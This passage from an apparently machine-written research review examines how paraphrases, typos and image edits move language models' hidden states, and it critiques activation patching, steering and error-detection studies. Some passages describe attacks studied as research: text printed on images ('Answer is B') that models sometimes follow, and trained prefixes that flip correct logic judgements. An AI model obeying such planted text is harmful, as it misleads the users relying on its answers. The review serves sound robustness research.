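But these divergences come from raw cosines, so Phi's could be smaller just because its hidden states share a larger common component. Centring the states might change which model appears to drift more, but it wouldn't change how many correct answers each one kept.

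Within a single model, divergence is somewhat related to failure, but only in the late layers. In Phi-3.5, for most kinds of corruption, divergence up to layer 14 was nearly the same for questions the model got wrong after corruption and questions it still answered correctly. The difference peaked between layers 28 and 32, at 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations for most kinds and about 0.9 for homophones. If divergence is roughly normally distributed in both groups, these differences correspond to AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.66 and about 0.74. In the other four models, the difference is also concentrated in deep layers. Labiosa and colleagues conclude that final-layer divergence on its own only weakly predicts failure.

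Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, conclude more generally from 11 small models that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart instead of clustering them. They put multiple-choice questions into 12 prompt templates and measured the distance between the resulting hidden states. In Llama-3.2-3B, this distance rose from nearly zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. By contrast, in an image classifier they cite, the states for pictures of the same class moved closer together through most of the layers.

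The comparison uses distances on different scales. For the image classifier, Liu and Chu first scaled every vector to length 1, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 is only possible without that step. Hidden states generally spread out with depth, as GPT-2's did, so the distance between two templates could rise to 70 even if they became more alike relative to other prompts. The fading divergence in Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B also suggests the conclusion is too general.

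The ranking of perturbations doesn't depend on the scale, because it compares changes within the same model. In most cases, typos in the instructions moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced a few words. Results from corrupted text may therefore overstate how far paraphrases move a model's hidden states.

### Copying hidden states between wordings

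The evidence so far is correlational, but activation patching changes hidden states directly. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". A researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its hidden states, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and replaces a chosen state with the corresponding saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the copied state carried information about the landmark.

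When a paraphrase causes a wrong answer, the researcher saves the model's internal states from the wording it answered correctly and copies them into the run on the paraphrase. If the correct answer returns, the copied states were sufficient to restore it. The reverse experiment copies states from the failed run into the successful one. If the answer becomes wrong, the model needed the original states to answer correctly.

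Restoring a state and disturbing it can give different results. Suppose a model needs both the price of a notebook and the number of notebooks, and a rewording disturbs its record of each. Restoring the price alone will not bring back the right answer, although disturbing the price alone would have been enough to cause the error. If the model instead keeps two copies of the price, restoring either one may repair the answer, while damaging only one leaves the answer unchanged. A successful patch therefore shows that a set of states can control the answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that it does not show that these states are necessary or that they are the only route to the answer.

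Han and colleagues used patching to try to restore correct answers. For the first 60 flipped pairs in each model, they replaced the states of the tokens that differed between the two versions, one layer at a time. This recovered the correct answer for 43 of the 60 pairs in Llama, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. They conclude that Llama's failures pass through a narrow bottleneck and call them "localized". They call Mistral's failures "distributed" and Qwen's "entangled".

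Their other experiment casts doubt on the bottleneck. They zeroed the output of either a layer's attention (which brings in information from other tokens) or its MLP (which processes each token separately). A case counted as recovered if this worked in at least one layer. Zeroing an MLP recovered 46 of Llama's 60 cases, slightly more than patching did, although zeros contain no information about the correct answer. On average, zeroing worked in about five different layers per problem, and in nearly six for attention.

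If removing any of several components restores the answer, the failure doesn't depend on one narrow pathway. A simpler explanation for the recovery is that many of Llama's flips are near ties, which almost any disturbance can reverse. To test this, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also patching in unrelated states. If these restore the answer equally often, the content of the patch doesn't matter.

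The distinction between "distributed" and "entangled" is even less secure. Han and colleagues base it on whether zeroing attention or zeroing MLPs recovers more cases. Zeroing attention recovered 27 cases in Mistral and 24 in Qwen, while zeroing MLPs recovered 21 and 29. With 60 cases per model, gaps of five or six could easily be due to chance.

Patching may also work less well in Mistral and Qwen for technical reasons. Labiosa and colleagues tested this by copying in the clean states at every layer at once. If the tokens of the two versions matched perfectly, this would recreate the clean run and restore every answer. It restored 100 percent of answers in Phi-3.5 and 90 percent in Llama-3-8B, but only 67 percent in Qwen2.5-7B, 60 percent in Gemma-2-9B and at most 65 percent in Mistral. They therefore treat single-layer results as reliable only in models where this test restores at least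 80 percent.

Han and colleagues report no such ceiling, and their lowest recoveries are for the same two models. Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" reverses the order of the number and the currency, so it isn't obvious which hidden state should replace which. The ceilings come from corrupted text and, for Mistral, from a different version of the model, so they can't fully explain the recoveries of 3 and 0. But they are a reason not to assume that these numbers show where the errors arise.

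### How much recovery the method guarantees

Patching would produce some recovery wherever the error came from. If a researcher replaces the states of every token in the reworded question before the first layer, the model is in effect given the original question, so it will give its original answer. A patch at layer 1 or 2 does nearly the same. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a patched state already includes the effects of clean versions of all the earlier layers, and that every later layer then works from clean input.

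The final layer's hidden state at the last token completely determines the next token, which is also why the margin guarantee holds there. Copying that state from a successful run into a failed one therefore reproduces the successful run's next token. If the answer is one word, recovery at this layer is certain, so it gives no evidence about what caused the error.

These two effects explain why studies disagree about which layers matter most. Labiosa and colleagues found that patching helped most in the early layers, which were layers 1 to 8 in Phi-3.5 and layer 1 in Llama-3-8B, with some benefit up to layer 8. In Qwen2.5-14B, patching a single layer recovered an average of 73 percent of failures when that layer was in the first third of the network, 71 percent when it was in the middle third and 42 percent when it was in the last third. Patching the final layer recovered 26 percent.

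The decline is largely to be expected when a patch covers the whole question. As the model writes its solution, each new token draws on the question's hidden states at every layer. A patch at layer 1 makes nearly all of those states clean, while a patch at the last layer leaves them all corrupted except the one that produces the first token of the solution. The 26 percent is also little better than the 20.5 percent success rate that Labiosa and colleagues obtained with random noise, which shows how easily a disturbance can change a long solution.

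Shi and colleagues found the opposite trend because they patched only the final token of the input. For each reworded, reformatted, extended or translated question in EpiStableBench, they replaced that token's state at one layer with the state from the original wording. As a control, they used the state from a different question of the same type, such as one about another person's native language. The table shows how often the model then gave the target answer.

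| Depth of the patched layer | Same question's state | Different question's state |
|---|---|---|
| 40–50% | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 50–75% | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Last quarter | 0.87 | 0.07 |

The control makes this the most informative of these patching experiments. At 40 to 50 percent of the network's depth, the result hardly depends on which question the state comes from, so the final token probably carries little information about the specific answer there. In the last quarter of the network, the right question's state nearly always produces the target answer, and another question's state nearly always prevents it.

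This result supports the choice of late layers for LSS and KTS. But the last quarter includes the final layer, where the state has to carry the specific answer, and because 0.87 is an average over the whole quarter, it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from that layer. The result also doesn't show that drift in these states causes errors, because a patch can supply an answer without correcting whatever went wrong earlier.

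*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) copies a single late hidden state from a run in which a model reasons step by step into a run in which the model must answer immediately. Some of these states are enough to produce the correct answer. The second run never worked the problem out, so the patch supplied the answer rather than repairing a calculation. A late state from the original wording of Ana's problem could supply "15" in the same way.

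Liu and Chu's patching has the same limitation. They overwrote one template's hidden state with another's and measured the remaining gap between the two runs in the log-probability of the correct answer. In Qwen1.5-4B, the gap was 2.49 without patching, so one template made the answer about 12 times as probable as the other. Patching at a quarter, half and three quarters of the model's depth reduced the gap to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73, the last of which is a factor of about two. They conclude that the distance between hidden states causes prompt sensitivity.

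Replacing the states of all the tokens would have given the later layers identical input and reduced the gap to zero. A remaining gap suggests that the experiment replaced only the final token's state, so the later layers could still draw on the other tokens. A deeper patch leaves fewer layers that can do this, and a patch at the final layer must close the gap. The experiment shows that the difference passes through these hidden states, but that was already certain because the difference has no other route to the output. The experiment can't show that a smaller distance would produce a proportionally smaller effect, because the patch removes both the direction and the length of the drift.

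An index based only on the final token can miss influences that still act through other tokens, even very late in the network. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure*, Chen (2026) trained short sequences of vectors that turn a model's correct judgements into wrong ones when placed before a logic problem. These prefixes are not paraphrases, but they too leave the correct answer unchanged. Chen then copied states from the run without the prefix into the run with it and measured how much of the change in the answer's score this removed. Chen left out the final layer because copying the answer token's state there is nearly the same as reading out the scores from the run without the prefix.

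| Model | Patched layer | All prompt tokens | Answer token only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 of 40 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 32 of 36 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 of 60 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

In two of the three models, restoring the answer token alone had almost no effect, even with only five or seven layers remaining. Those layers must have recovered the prefix's influence from other tokens. Shi and colleagues' 0.87 was therefore not guaranteed outside the final layer either. But their task was easier in one respect, because the other tokens in their runs still expressed the same question and probably favoured the same answer, whereas Chen's prefix continued to favour the wrong one.

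Labiosa and colleagues' central result is a negative correlation across layers between how much the hidden states diverge and how much patching helps (−0.88 in Phi-3.5 and −0.72 in Llama-3-8B). They conclude that the layers that diverge most are not the ones that cause the failure. In Llama, however, divergence builds up with depth while whole-question patching naturally becomes less effective, so the correlation would be negative wherever the error arose.

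Phi's result is harder to explain, because the paper describes both its divergence and its benefit from patching as greatest in the early layers, which would suggest a positive correlation. Each correlation rests on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations, because neighbouring layers have such similar values. Among the models that failed the 80 percent test, the correlation was −0.75 in Mistral, +0.03 in Qwen2.5-7B and +0.39 in Gemma.

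*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that changing how success is measured, or how the corrupted prompt is produced, could lead to different conclusions about the same model. A more revealing test for paraphrases would compare patches from the original wording, a second wording that the model also answered correctly, and an unrelated question. It would also run the patch in reverse, to see whether states from the wording that led to a wrong answer can break a correct one.

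### From restoring a state to repairing a model

A patch needs the hidden state from a wording that the model answered correctly, and anyone who has that wording already has the answer. A practical repair must work without it, and Han and colleagues tried two. In the first, they computed the average difference between the hidden states for original and altered problems and added it to new runs as a "steering vector". In the second, they retrained a few layers they had identified in their analysis.

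In Llama, steering recovered 12.2 percent of the flipped problems and retraining recovered 11.3 percent. Each method recovered 7.2 percent in Qwen, and in Mistral they recovered 5.2 and 4.9 percent, respectively. Editing Qwen's weights directly did slight harm. Han and colleagues think the ranking of the three models confirms their categories, since the "localized" failures were the easiest to repair. But if Llama's flips are mostly near ties, they would also be the easiest to reverse by accident. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how many of these recoveries are accidental.

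Labiosa and colleagues tested whether they could use their measurements to choose which layers to repair. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model, on corrupted GSM8K problems paired with the correct solutions. Each adapter covered about five neighbouring layers. The table shows the change in accuracy on corrupted problems, in percentage points, averaged over three training runs.

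| Layers adapted | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | – |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All layers | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Most adapters did harm, and none helped much. Mistral and Gemma are missing because Mistral's results depended heavily on the training settings and Gemma's accuracy barely changed.

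According to the paper's abstract, the layers flagged by its diagnostics were the most damaging places for an adapter in every model in the table, but the figures support a weaker claim. In Phi, layers 1 to 8 were flagged by patching, but adapters there caused a loss of about 1 point, and the worst result came from layers 10 to 14. In Llama, the adapter on layers 5 to 9 did serious harm, but when Labiosa and colleagues repeated the training and added layers 10 to 14, the loss there was 12.2 points. In Qwen, the worst layers had looked the most promising on two measures of the model's weights and gradients.

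In Llama and Qwen, divergence is largest in the deepest layers, which are also the safest places for an adapter. A rule against placing adapters where divergence is largest would therefore be wrong for these two models. Adapters consistently did harm in the middle layers and had almost no effect in the deepest ones.

Labiosa and colleagues attribute the harm to "cascade disruption", in which an early change disturbs every later layer, even on clean text. They compared the adapted and original models on clean problems and found this pattern, with the earliest adapters causing the largest total disturbance. But the total covers every layer after the adapter, so it includes more layers when the adapter is early. The totals also don't closely match the accuracy results. In all three models, the adapter on layers 0 to 4 did less harm than one in the middle.

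The training itself may be part of the cause. Adapting every layer lowered accuracy on clean problems by 8.1 to 14.1 points, about as much as on corrupted ones, so the adapters made the models worse at mathematics in general. On MMLU, where the model gives a short answer instead of a long solution, the effect nearly vanished, and the only clear loss was 1.8 points, from adapting layers 10 to 14 in Phi. Labiosa and colleagues suggest that small disturbances accumulate as a model writes a long solution, but they have not tested tasks of intermediate length.

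## When internal stability and correct behaviour come apart

Larger shifts in hidden states do not always mean more failures. Under typos, Llama-3-8B's hidden states drifted further than Phi-3.5's, yet Llama kept more of its correct answers. A stability index can underestimate robustness when the states move a long way but the answer stays correct, and overestimate it when the states barely move but the answer is wrong.

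### The answer stays while the representation moves

The most detailed study of answers that stay the same when the input changes uses images. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about pictures, and edited the pictures slightly instead of rewording the questions. They shifted each picture sideways by up to 16 pixels, padded or cropped its edges, shrank it to 90 percent of its size, or rotated it by 30 degrees. They also printed a short message on it, such as "Answer is B", always naming an option the model had not chosen. Each picture had at least 24 altered versions.

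The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-2B on SEEDBench, a set of questions about everyday scenes. The last column compares the average drift with the between-item distance, which here is the average distance between the states for unrelated pictures.

| Edit | Trials with an answer flip (%) | Drift (% of between-item distance) |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Pad or crop | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Shrink | 7.9 | 4.8 |
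| Shrink and pad | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| Rotate | 12.2 | 8.8 |
| Print an answer | 19.2 | 77.7 |

At least one answer flipped for 37.6 percent of pictures. About 8 percent of all trials flipped, so if flips were spread randomly, at least 86 percent of pictures would have had one across 24 versions. The flips must therefore be concentrated in a minority of pictures, as one would expect if some questions have small margins. Many flips also do no harm. In one run of 3,500 pictures, 2,821 trials went from right to wrong and 2,690 from wrong to right.

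Some of these edits may not preserve meaning. Rotating a picture, for example, can change the correct answer to a question about which object is above another. To check this, Wani and colleagues applied blur and compression, which can't move objects, to 100 pictures from another dataset, and answers still flipped in 8.0 and 7.4 percent of trials, respectively. The printed message is harder to defend as a meaning-preserving edit. An empty box in the same place flipped only 4.3 percent of answers and a box of random letters 6.4 percent, so most of the effect comes from the model reading the message and sometimes following it.

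The drift for printed messages gives a stability index of 0.56, compared with 0.96 for a shifted picture. Wani and colleagues conclude that a model can keep its answer while its internal state moves to a region that normally belongs to unrelated pictures.

The study measures drift using the model's internal states from the answer it writes freely. If the message leads the model to write something different, the states differ because the words do. The study determines flips separately, by scoring the listed options, so the written answer can change without a recorded flip. The drift also varies widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 89 percentage points around the mean of 78. That would fit a mixture of unchanged answers with almost no drift and rewritten answers with a lot of drift.

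Wani and colleagues acknowledge that free-form answers add this kind of variation, and say they rely on other states for their conclusions about drift. But they report the comparison with unrelated pictures only for states taken from written answers. At the last token before the answer, the state's average cosine similarity to the original is 0.995 for a shifted picture and 0.918 for one with a printed message. The message therefore changes the state before the model writes anything, but it is hard to judge how large the change is without knowing the distance between unrelated pictures at that token.

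A smaller problem is that the averages pool trials that flipped with trials that didn't. Even if every flipped trial had drifted as far as an unrelated picture, the other trials would still have drifted 72 percent of that distance on average.

### Near misses or harmless movement?

When a paraphrase changes a model's internal state a lot but not its answer, the answer could have been close to changing, and a slightly different edit might flip it. The internal change could also be one that doesn't affect the output of the model's final step.

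The table offers some support for the first reading, because the kinds of edit that move the states furthest also flip the most answers, and the two rankings match exactly. The ranking is the same for the state just before the answer, so changed answers can't explain it. In Gemma-3-4B, which has published figures for eight kinds of edit, the rank correlation between this earlier drift and the flip rate is 0.93. But these comparisons are between kinds of edit, and a more severe edit may simply increase both drift and flips. They don't show that, among pictures rotated by the same angle, the ones with the largest drift are the ones the model gets wrong.

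Comparing models weakens the case for treating internal stability as a sign of robustness. Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B fail about equally often, but Gemma looks far more stable on the index. Printed messages flip 19.2 percent of Qwen's answers and 20.3 percent of Gemma's. Gemma's drift, however, is only 18 percent of its between-item distance, which gives it an index of 0.85, compared with 0.56 for Qwen.

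A better test would take trials in which the answer survived one edit and check whether, at a fixed original margin, answers flip more often under other edits in the trials with larger drift. The study has all the data this requires, including margins and at least 24 versions of each picture, but does not report such a test. Until someone runs one, most of the drift seems harmless, because little of the drift in Shi and colleagues' image study lay in directions that affect the answer.

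Wani and colleagues also measured how sharply the vectors of neighbouring image patches differ. For shifted pictures, this measure rose by an average of 15 in flipped trials and 10 in all trials, with a standard deviation of nearly 70 in both. They rightly say that it can't predict failures by itself.

### Larger models are not more stable

The same study compared models of different sizes within three families.

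| Model | Accuracy (%) | Pictures with any flip (%) | Flips from printed messages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7 | 37.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4 | 47.6 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7 | 39.7 | 19.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0 | 19.9 | 7.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9 | 25.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0 | 67.1 | 31.6 |

In each family, the smallest model is the least accurate and has the fewest flips. (Qwen3-VL-32B had even more flips, but its accuracy fell to 44.1 percent under this scoring method, so Wani and colleagues do not rely on it.) The most stable model, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, is right only a third of the time.

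Part of the trend could come from larger models reading better and so being more likely to follow a printed message. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3-12B also changed its answer more often than Gemma-3-4B when the picture was only shifted (14.5 versus 9.7 percent of trials). Wani and colleagues suggest that larger models have sharper but more fragile boundaries between answers. Comparing the margins of small and large models might test this idea, which flip rates alone can't do.

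### Errors that a model repeats

A model can also be stable and wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied self-consistent errors. They recorded the answer a model gives when it always picks the highest-scoring token. If that answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more and used a language model to check whether all 16 meant the same thing. If they did, the error counted as self-consistent, and otherwise as inconsistent.

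This criterion is less strict than it sounds. The study used a sampling temperature of 0.5, which squares the token probabilities before rescaling them and so makes likely answers more likely. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 80 percent and its only rival has 20 percent. After squaring and rescaling, the favourite has 94 percent, and all 15 samples will agree with it about 40 percent of the time. Some self-consistent errors may therefore have modest margins. The study also kept the wording the same, so it does not show that these errors would survive a paraphrase.

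On SciQ, a set of science questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters in the Qwen2.5 family and from 1 to 70 billion in the Llama family. The number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. The self-consistent errors may differ between model sizes, because a larger model may correct some of a smaller model's repeated errors and consistently make others where the smaller model's wrong answers varied.

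Tan and colleagues then tested four types of error detector. The simplest uses the average probability of the answer's tokens, and the second prompts the model to assess whether its own answer is true. The third, semantic entropy, samples ten answers, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. The fourth is a probe trained to detect errors from the hidden state at the last token. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ.

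| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Model's verdict on its own answer | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on other questions (TriviaQA) | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on SciQ, plus a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy fails on this test because self-consistent errors are selected for having samples that all agree, while the correct answers used for comparison include some whose samples vary. A detector that measures disagreement will therefore tend to rate the errors as slightly safer than the correct answers. Any stability index based on the model's answers would have the same problem.

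The probes are more informative. Their scores of 0.73 and 0.79 show that the position of a hidden state still carries some information about whether a repeated answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues did not measure drift or spread, so some of these errors may have unstable hidden states.

The last row of the table adds a probe trained on the hidden states of another model reading the same question and answer. This helps because models rarely share these errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's own states. A much larger model may be able to answer more of the questions correctly, but even Llama-3.2-3B raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85.

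### False statements with stable internal patterns

There is some direct evidence that false statements can look stable inside a model. Noël (2025), in *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, treats a sentence's tokens as points in a network, with attention as the strength of the links between them. If strongly linked tokens have similar hidden states, the pattern of states across the network is smooth. If their states differ sharply, more of the pattern's energy is at high frequencies.

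In GPT-2, the high-frequency share at the final layer was 0.14 for true statements and 0.22 for logical errors such as "Two plus two equals seven". Semantic errors, which are false but not self-contradictory, scored nearly the same as true statements on the main measures and varied just as little between runs. The clearest difference was in connectivity, a measure of how tightly the whole network of tokens is connected, which rose from 0.77 to 0.81.

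That difference does not carry over to newer models. Connectivity was 0.03 lower for semantic errors than for true statements in both Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B, and it fell from 0.80 to 0.20 in Qwen2.5-7B. In all three, semantic errors also spread their energy more evenly over the frequencies than true statements did.

The samples are very small, with three runs per condition in the GPT-2 models. The runs appear to use different statements, and if so, the variation between them partly reflects the statements' content. A detector based on connectivity classified 88.75 percent of 80 statements correctly, but calling every statement true would have scored 62.5 percent. Noël also tuned the detector's thresholds separately for each subject, without saying whether the tuning used statements other than the 80 tested. The study is best read as an example of errors that show up only weakly in some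 internal measures, none of which measures spread across paraphrases.

### Errors that another wording corrects

Paraphrases can help separate errors that come and go from errors that persist. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) call a confident error a "semantic illusion" if at least one equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer. If none does, they call it a "confabulation". They put answers that express uncertainty in a separate category.

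A model can confabulate without making a self-consistent error. If it names a different wrong author for every wording of a question, it is confabulating, but its answers are highly unstable. Conversely, a model may give the same wrong answer 16 times to one wording and answer the next wording correctly.

Kim and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on factual questions. With ten variants of each question, 62 percent of errors were semantic illusions, 36 percent were confabulations and 2 percent expressed uncertainty. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4 percent and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32 percent. The model would therefore express uncertainty for most of the persistent errors if given the chance.

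The share of semantic illusions probably overstates how much the models know, because a question needs only one correct answer to count. A model whose guesses are right 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of being right at least once in ten tries. Gemma answered the median semantic illusion correctly on only 17 percent of 30 paraphrases, and Llama on 13 percent. Making a model answer every paraphrase of such a question consistently could easily settle it on a wrong answer, as the bias-variance decomposition predicts.

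The labels are nevertheless fairly reliable. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on all 30 (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). More paraphrases can turn confabulations into semantic illusions but not the reverse, so the confabulation rate is an upper limit on how often the model cannot give the right answer under any paraphrase.

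The distinction also matters for correcting errors. Seven methods that use uncertainty to find errors corrected 29.5 percent of the semantic illusions they flagged but only 3.9 percent of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20 percent of confabulations. The seven methods failed to detect about a third of each type. When models were invited to express uncertainty, the methods missed half of the remaining confabulations, though results varied widely between methods.

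Methods that read a model's internal states were the exception. They detected confabulations better than semantic illusions, no matter how many variants Kim and colleagues used for the labels. This fits the results for probes on self-consistent errors, but only four methods read internal states, and two of them also use other signals.

### One count, five wordings

A counting task shows what an error that depends on wording can look like inside a model. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B a list in which the word "apple" appears ten times and asked for the count in five ways. Venkatesh used the logit lens to record the leading number before and after the MLP in layer 26 of the model's 28 layers.

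| Instruction | Before | After | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the number of times "apple" appears | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| How many times does the word "apple" appear | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The list first, then the question | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Tally the occurrences of "apple" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Count "apple" in the list | 8 | 8 | 8 |

For the first two wordings, the correct intermediate number ranks first before this step, but one ends in 14 and the other in 10. For the last three, 8 ranks first, yet one of them still ends in the right answer. An index based on this intermediate number would rate the first two wordings as perfectly stable and would not reflect the change in the final answer between them.

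The full hidden states could still differ, because the lens shows only which number is ahead. In the first two wordings, the MLP raises the score of 14 relative to that of 10, by 1.75 in one and 1.06 in the other. The 1.06 increase may be too small to overcome 10's existing lead.

Venkatesh argues that the model represents the count correctly but fails to pass it on. A linear probe trained on lists of 3 to 15 words explained about 95 percent of the variance in the count from the final token's state at layer 26. However, each additional word also makes the prompt one token longer, so the probe may be detecting prompt length. Removing the MLP's contribution at layer 26 left the answer at 14, and replacing it with an average from other lists changed the answer to 11. The MLP therefore affects the error, but neither change restored the correct count.

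### Exposing repeated errors with noise

Rewording a question can't expose an error that the model repeats under every wording. In *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) propose disturbing the model's input vectors and watching its gradient, the list of changes to the weights that would most quickly make the model's answer more probable. They expect many weights to support a well-learned fact, so that a disturbance hardly affects the gradient. They think a repeated error rests on brittle memorisation, so a disturbance should change the gradient sharply.

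Their method first finds the name in the model's answer, such as "Christopher Nolan", and computes the gradient g for that name with respect to the weights of the last layer. It then adds random noise to the vectors of the question's tokens and computes a second gradient, g′. The score is

S = ‖g‖ · (1 − cos(g, g′))

A high score is meant to indicate an error. If g has length 2 and the noise turns it by 60 degrees, the cosine is 0.5 and the score is 1. If g has length 0.1, the same turn gives a score of only 0.05.

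Liew and colleagues tested the method on repeated errors by sampling five answers to each question and keeping only the questions on which the answers largely agreed. The table compares their score's AUROC with that of the best of six other detectors.

| Model and questions | Gradient score | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.74 | 0.62 |
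| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The gradient score performs best in every comparison, but by a wide margin only on SQuAD. On Natural Questions with Llama-3-8B, the second-best method is a form of semantic entropy that only counts how many sampled answers fall into each group. If the sampled answers to each question had all agreed, this method would have given every question the same score, and its AUROC would have been 0.5. Its AUROC was 0.76, so the supposedly repeated errors still varied, which makes this an easier test than Tan and colleagues' requirement of 16 matching answers.

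The advantage also depends on how answers are graded. On the full question sets, the gradient score was the best detector of wrong answers in all 12 comparisons when answers were graded by similarity of meaning, but in only six when they were graded by word overlap with the reference answer. Liew and colleagues attribute the difference to the rigidity of word overlap, which can reject a correct answer phrased differently. That is a fair point, but the size of the advantage remains uncertain.

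The theory behind the score assumes that the gradient is zero before the noise is added, but the score multiplies everything by the length of that gradient. If the assumption held exactly, every answer would score zero. In practice the gradient is not zero, and its length depends heavily on confidence. For a one-token answer with a single rival, raising the answer's probability from 80 to 99 percent makes the gradient about 20 times shorter if nothing else changes. None of the six other detectors uses the probability of the name alone, so part of the score's gain over them may come from measuring confidence on the name itself.

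Liew and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They computed the curvature itself (how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change) for 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, all with a probability above 80 percent. Curvature was 2.5 times as large for the errors on average, and its correlation with the score was 0.86. But curvature also falls as confidence rises, and answers with probabilities of 81 and 99 percent could both be in the sample. Matching the correct and incorrect answers on probability would show whether a difference remains.

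The method is meant to examine the immediate surroundings of the input, but at the standard setting the noise is 8 to 47 times as long as the input vectors. Even at the lowest setting, it is 8 to 47 percent of their length. The paper reports that changing the noise level alters performance by less than 2 percent, yet on SQuAD with Llama-2-7B the AUROC ranges from 0.69 to 0.80.

The kind of disturbance seems to matter little. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, noise gave an AUROC of 0.763, and the irrelevant prompt "I just drank a coffee" gave 0.760. The published scores for the prompt "Please answer this:" match those for noise to four decimal places in all six tests, so these may not be separate experiments. If nearly any disturbance works, the length of the original gradient may account for most of the method's performance. Reporting the AUROC for that length without the second factor would show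 whether it does.

Liew and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs access to the model's weights and an answer containing a name, and that it may flag rare facts, which a model may also have memorised from few examples. A common misconception poses the opposite problem, because one that a model has read in many contexts should have the same broad support as a fact. On TruthfulQA, which is built around such misconceptions, the AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.70 for three models, so the score was still somewhat informative. Paraphrasing was the weakest disturbance tested in five of six comparisons, with an AUROC of 0.70 on TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B.

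## Estimating stability without paraphrases

Measuring how paraphrases move a model's hidden states takes a lot of work, because people have to check each paraphrase for changes of meaning and the model has to process every version separately. This is practical in a research project but not in a chatbot that needs a reliability score for each answer within seconds.

Rough paraphrases can still help identify unreliable answers. In *Consistency and Uncertainty* (2024), disagreement between answers did so even though some of the machine-written rewordings of questions about pictures changed the original meaning. But rough paraphrases don't save computing. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that sampling ten answers and checking whether they agree predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81, but took ten times as much computing as a single answer.

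Researchers have tried varying things that are easier to change than the prompt's wording, such as the hidden state, the randomly sampled answer, or the layer at which they read the state. Another approach is to train a classifier to predict from a single run whether the answer would stay the same if the prompt were reworded.

### Pushing the final hidden state

A researcher can move the final hidden state directly, without a paraphrase, and see how the output changes. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) describes one version of this, called CCPS. For each token of an answer, CCPS finds the direction in which a small move lowers that token's probability fastest. It then pushes the state 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 units in that direction and recomputes the scores of all tokens after each push.

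The method summarises the response in 75 numbers per token, including the original probability, the margin after the pushes and the distance at which another token takes the lead. A small neural network uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the answer is right. For multiple-choice questions, it learns from 18,650 examples, each labelled with whether the model answered correctly.

When only two tokens are possible, the flip distance is the same as the safe distance from the margin guarantee. The gradient of −log p, where p is the probability of the chosen token, is

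−(1 − p)·w

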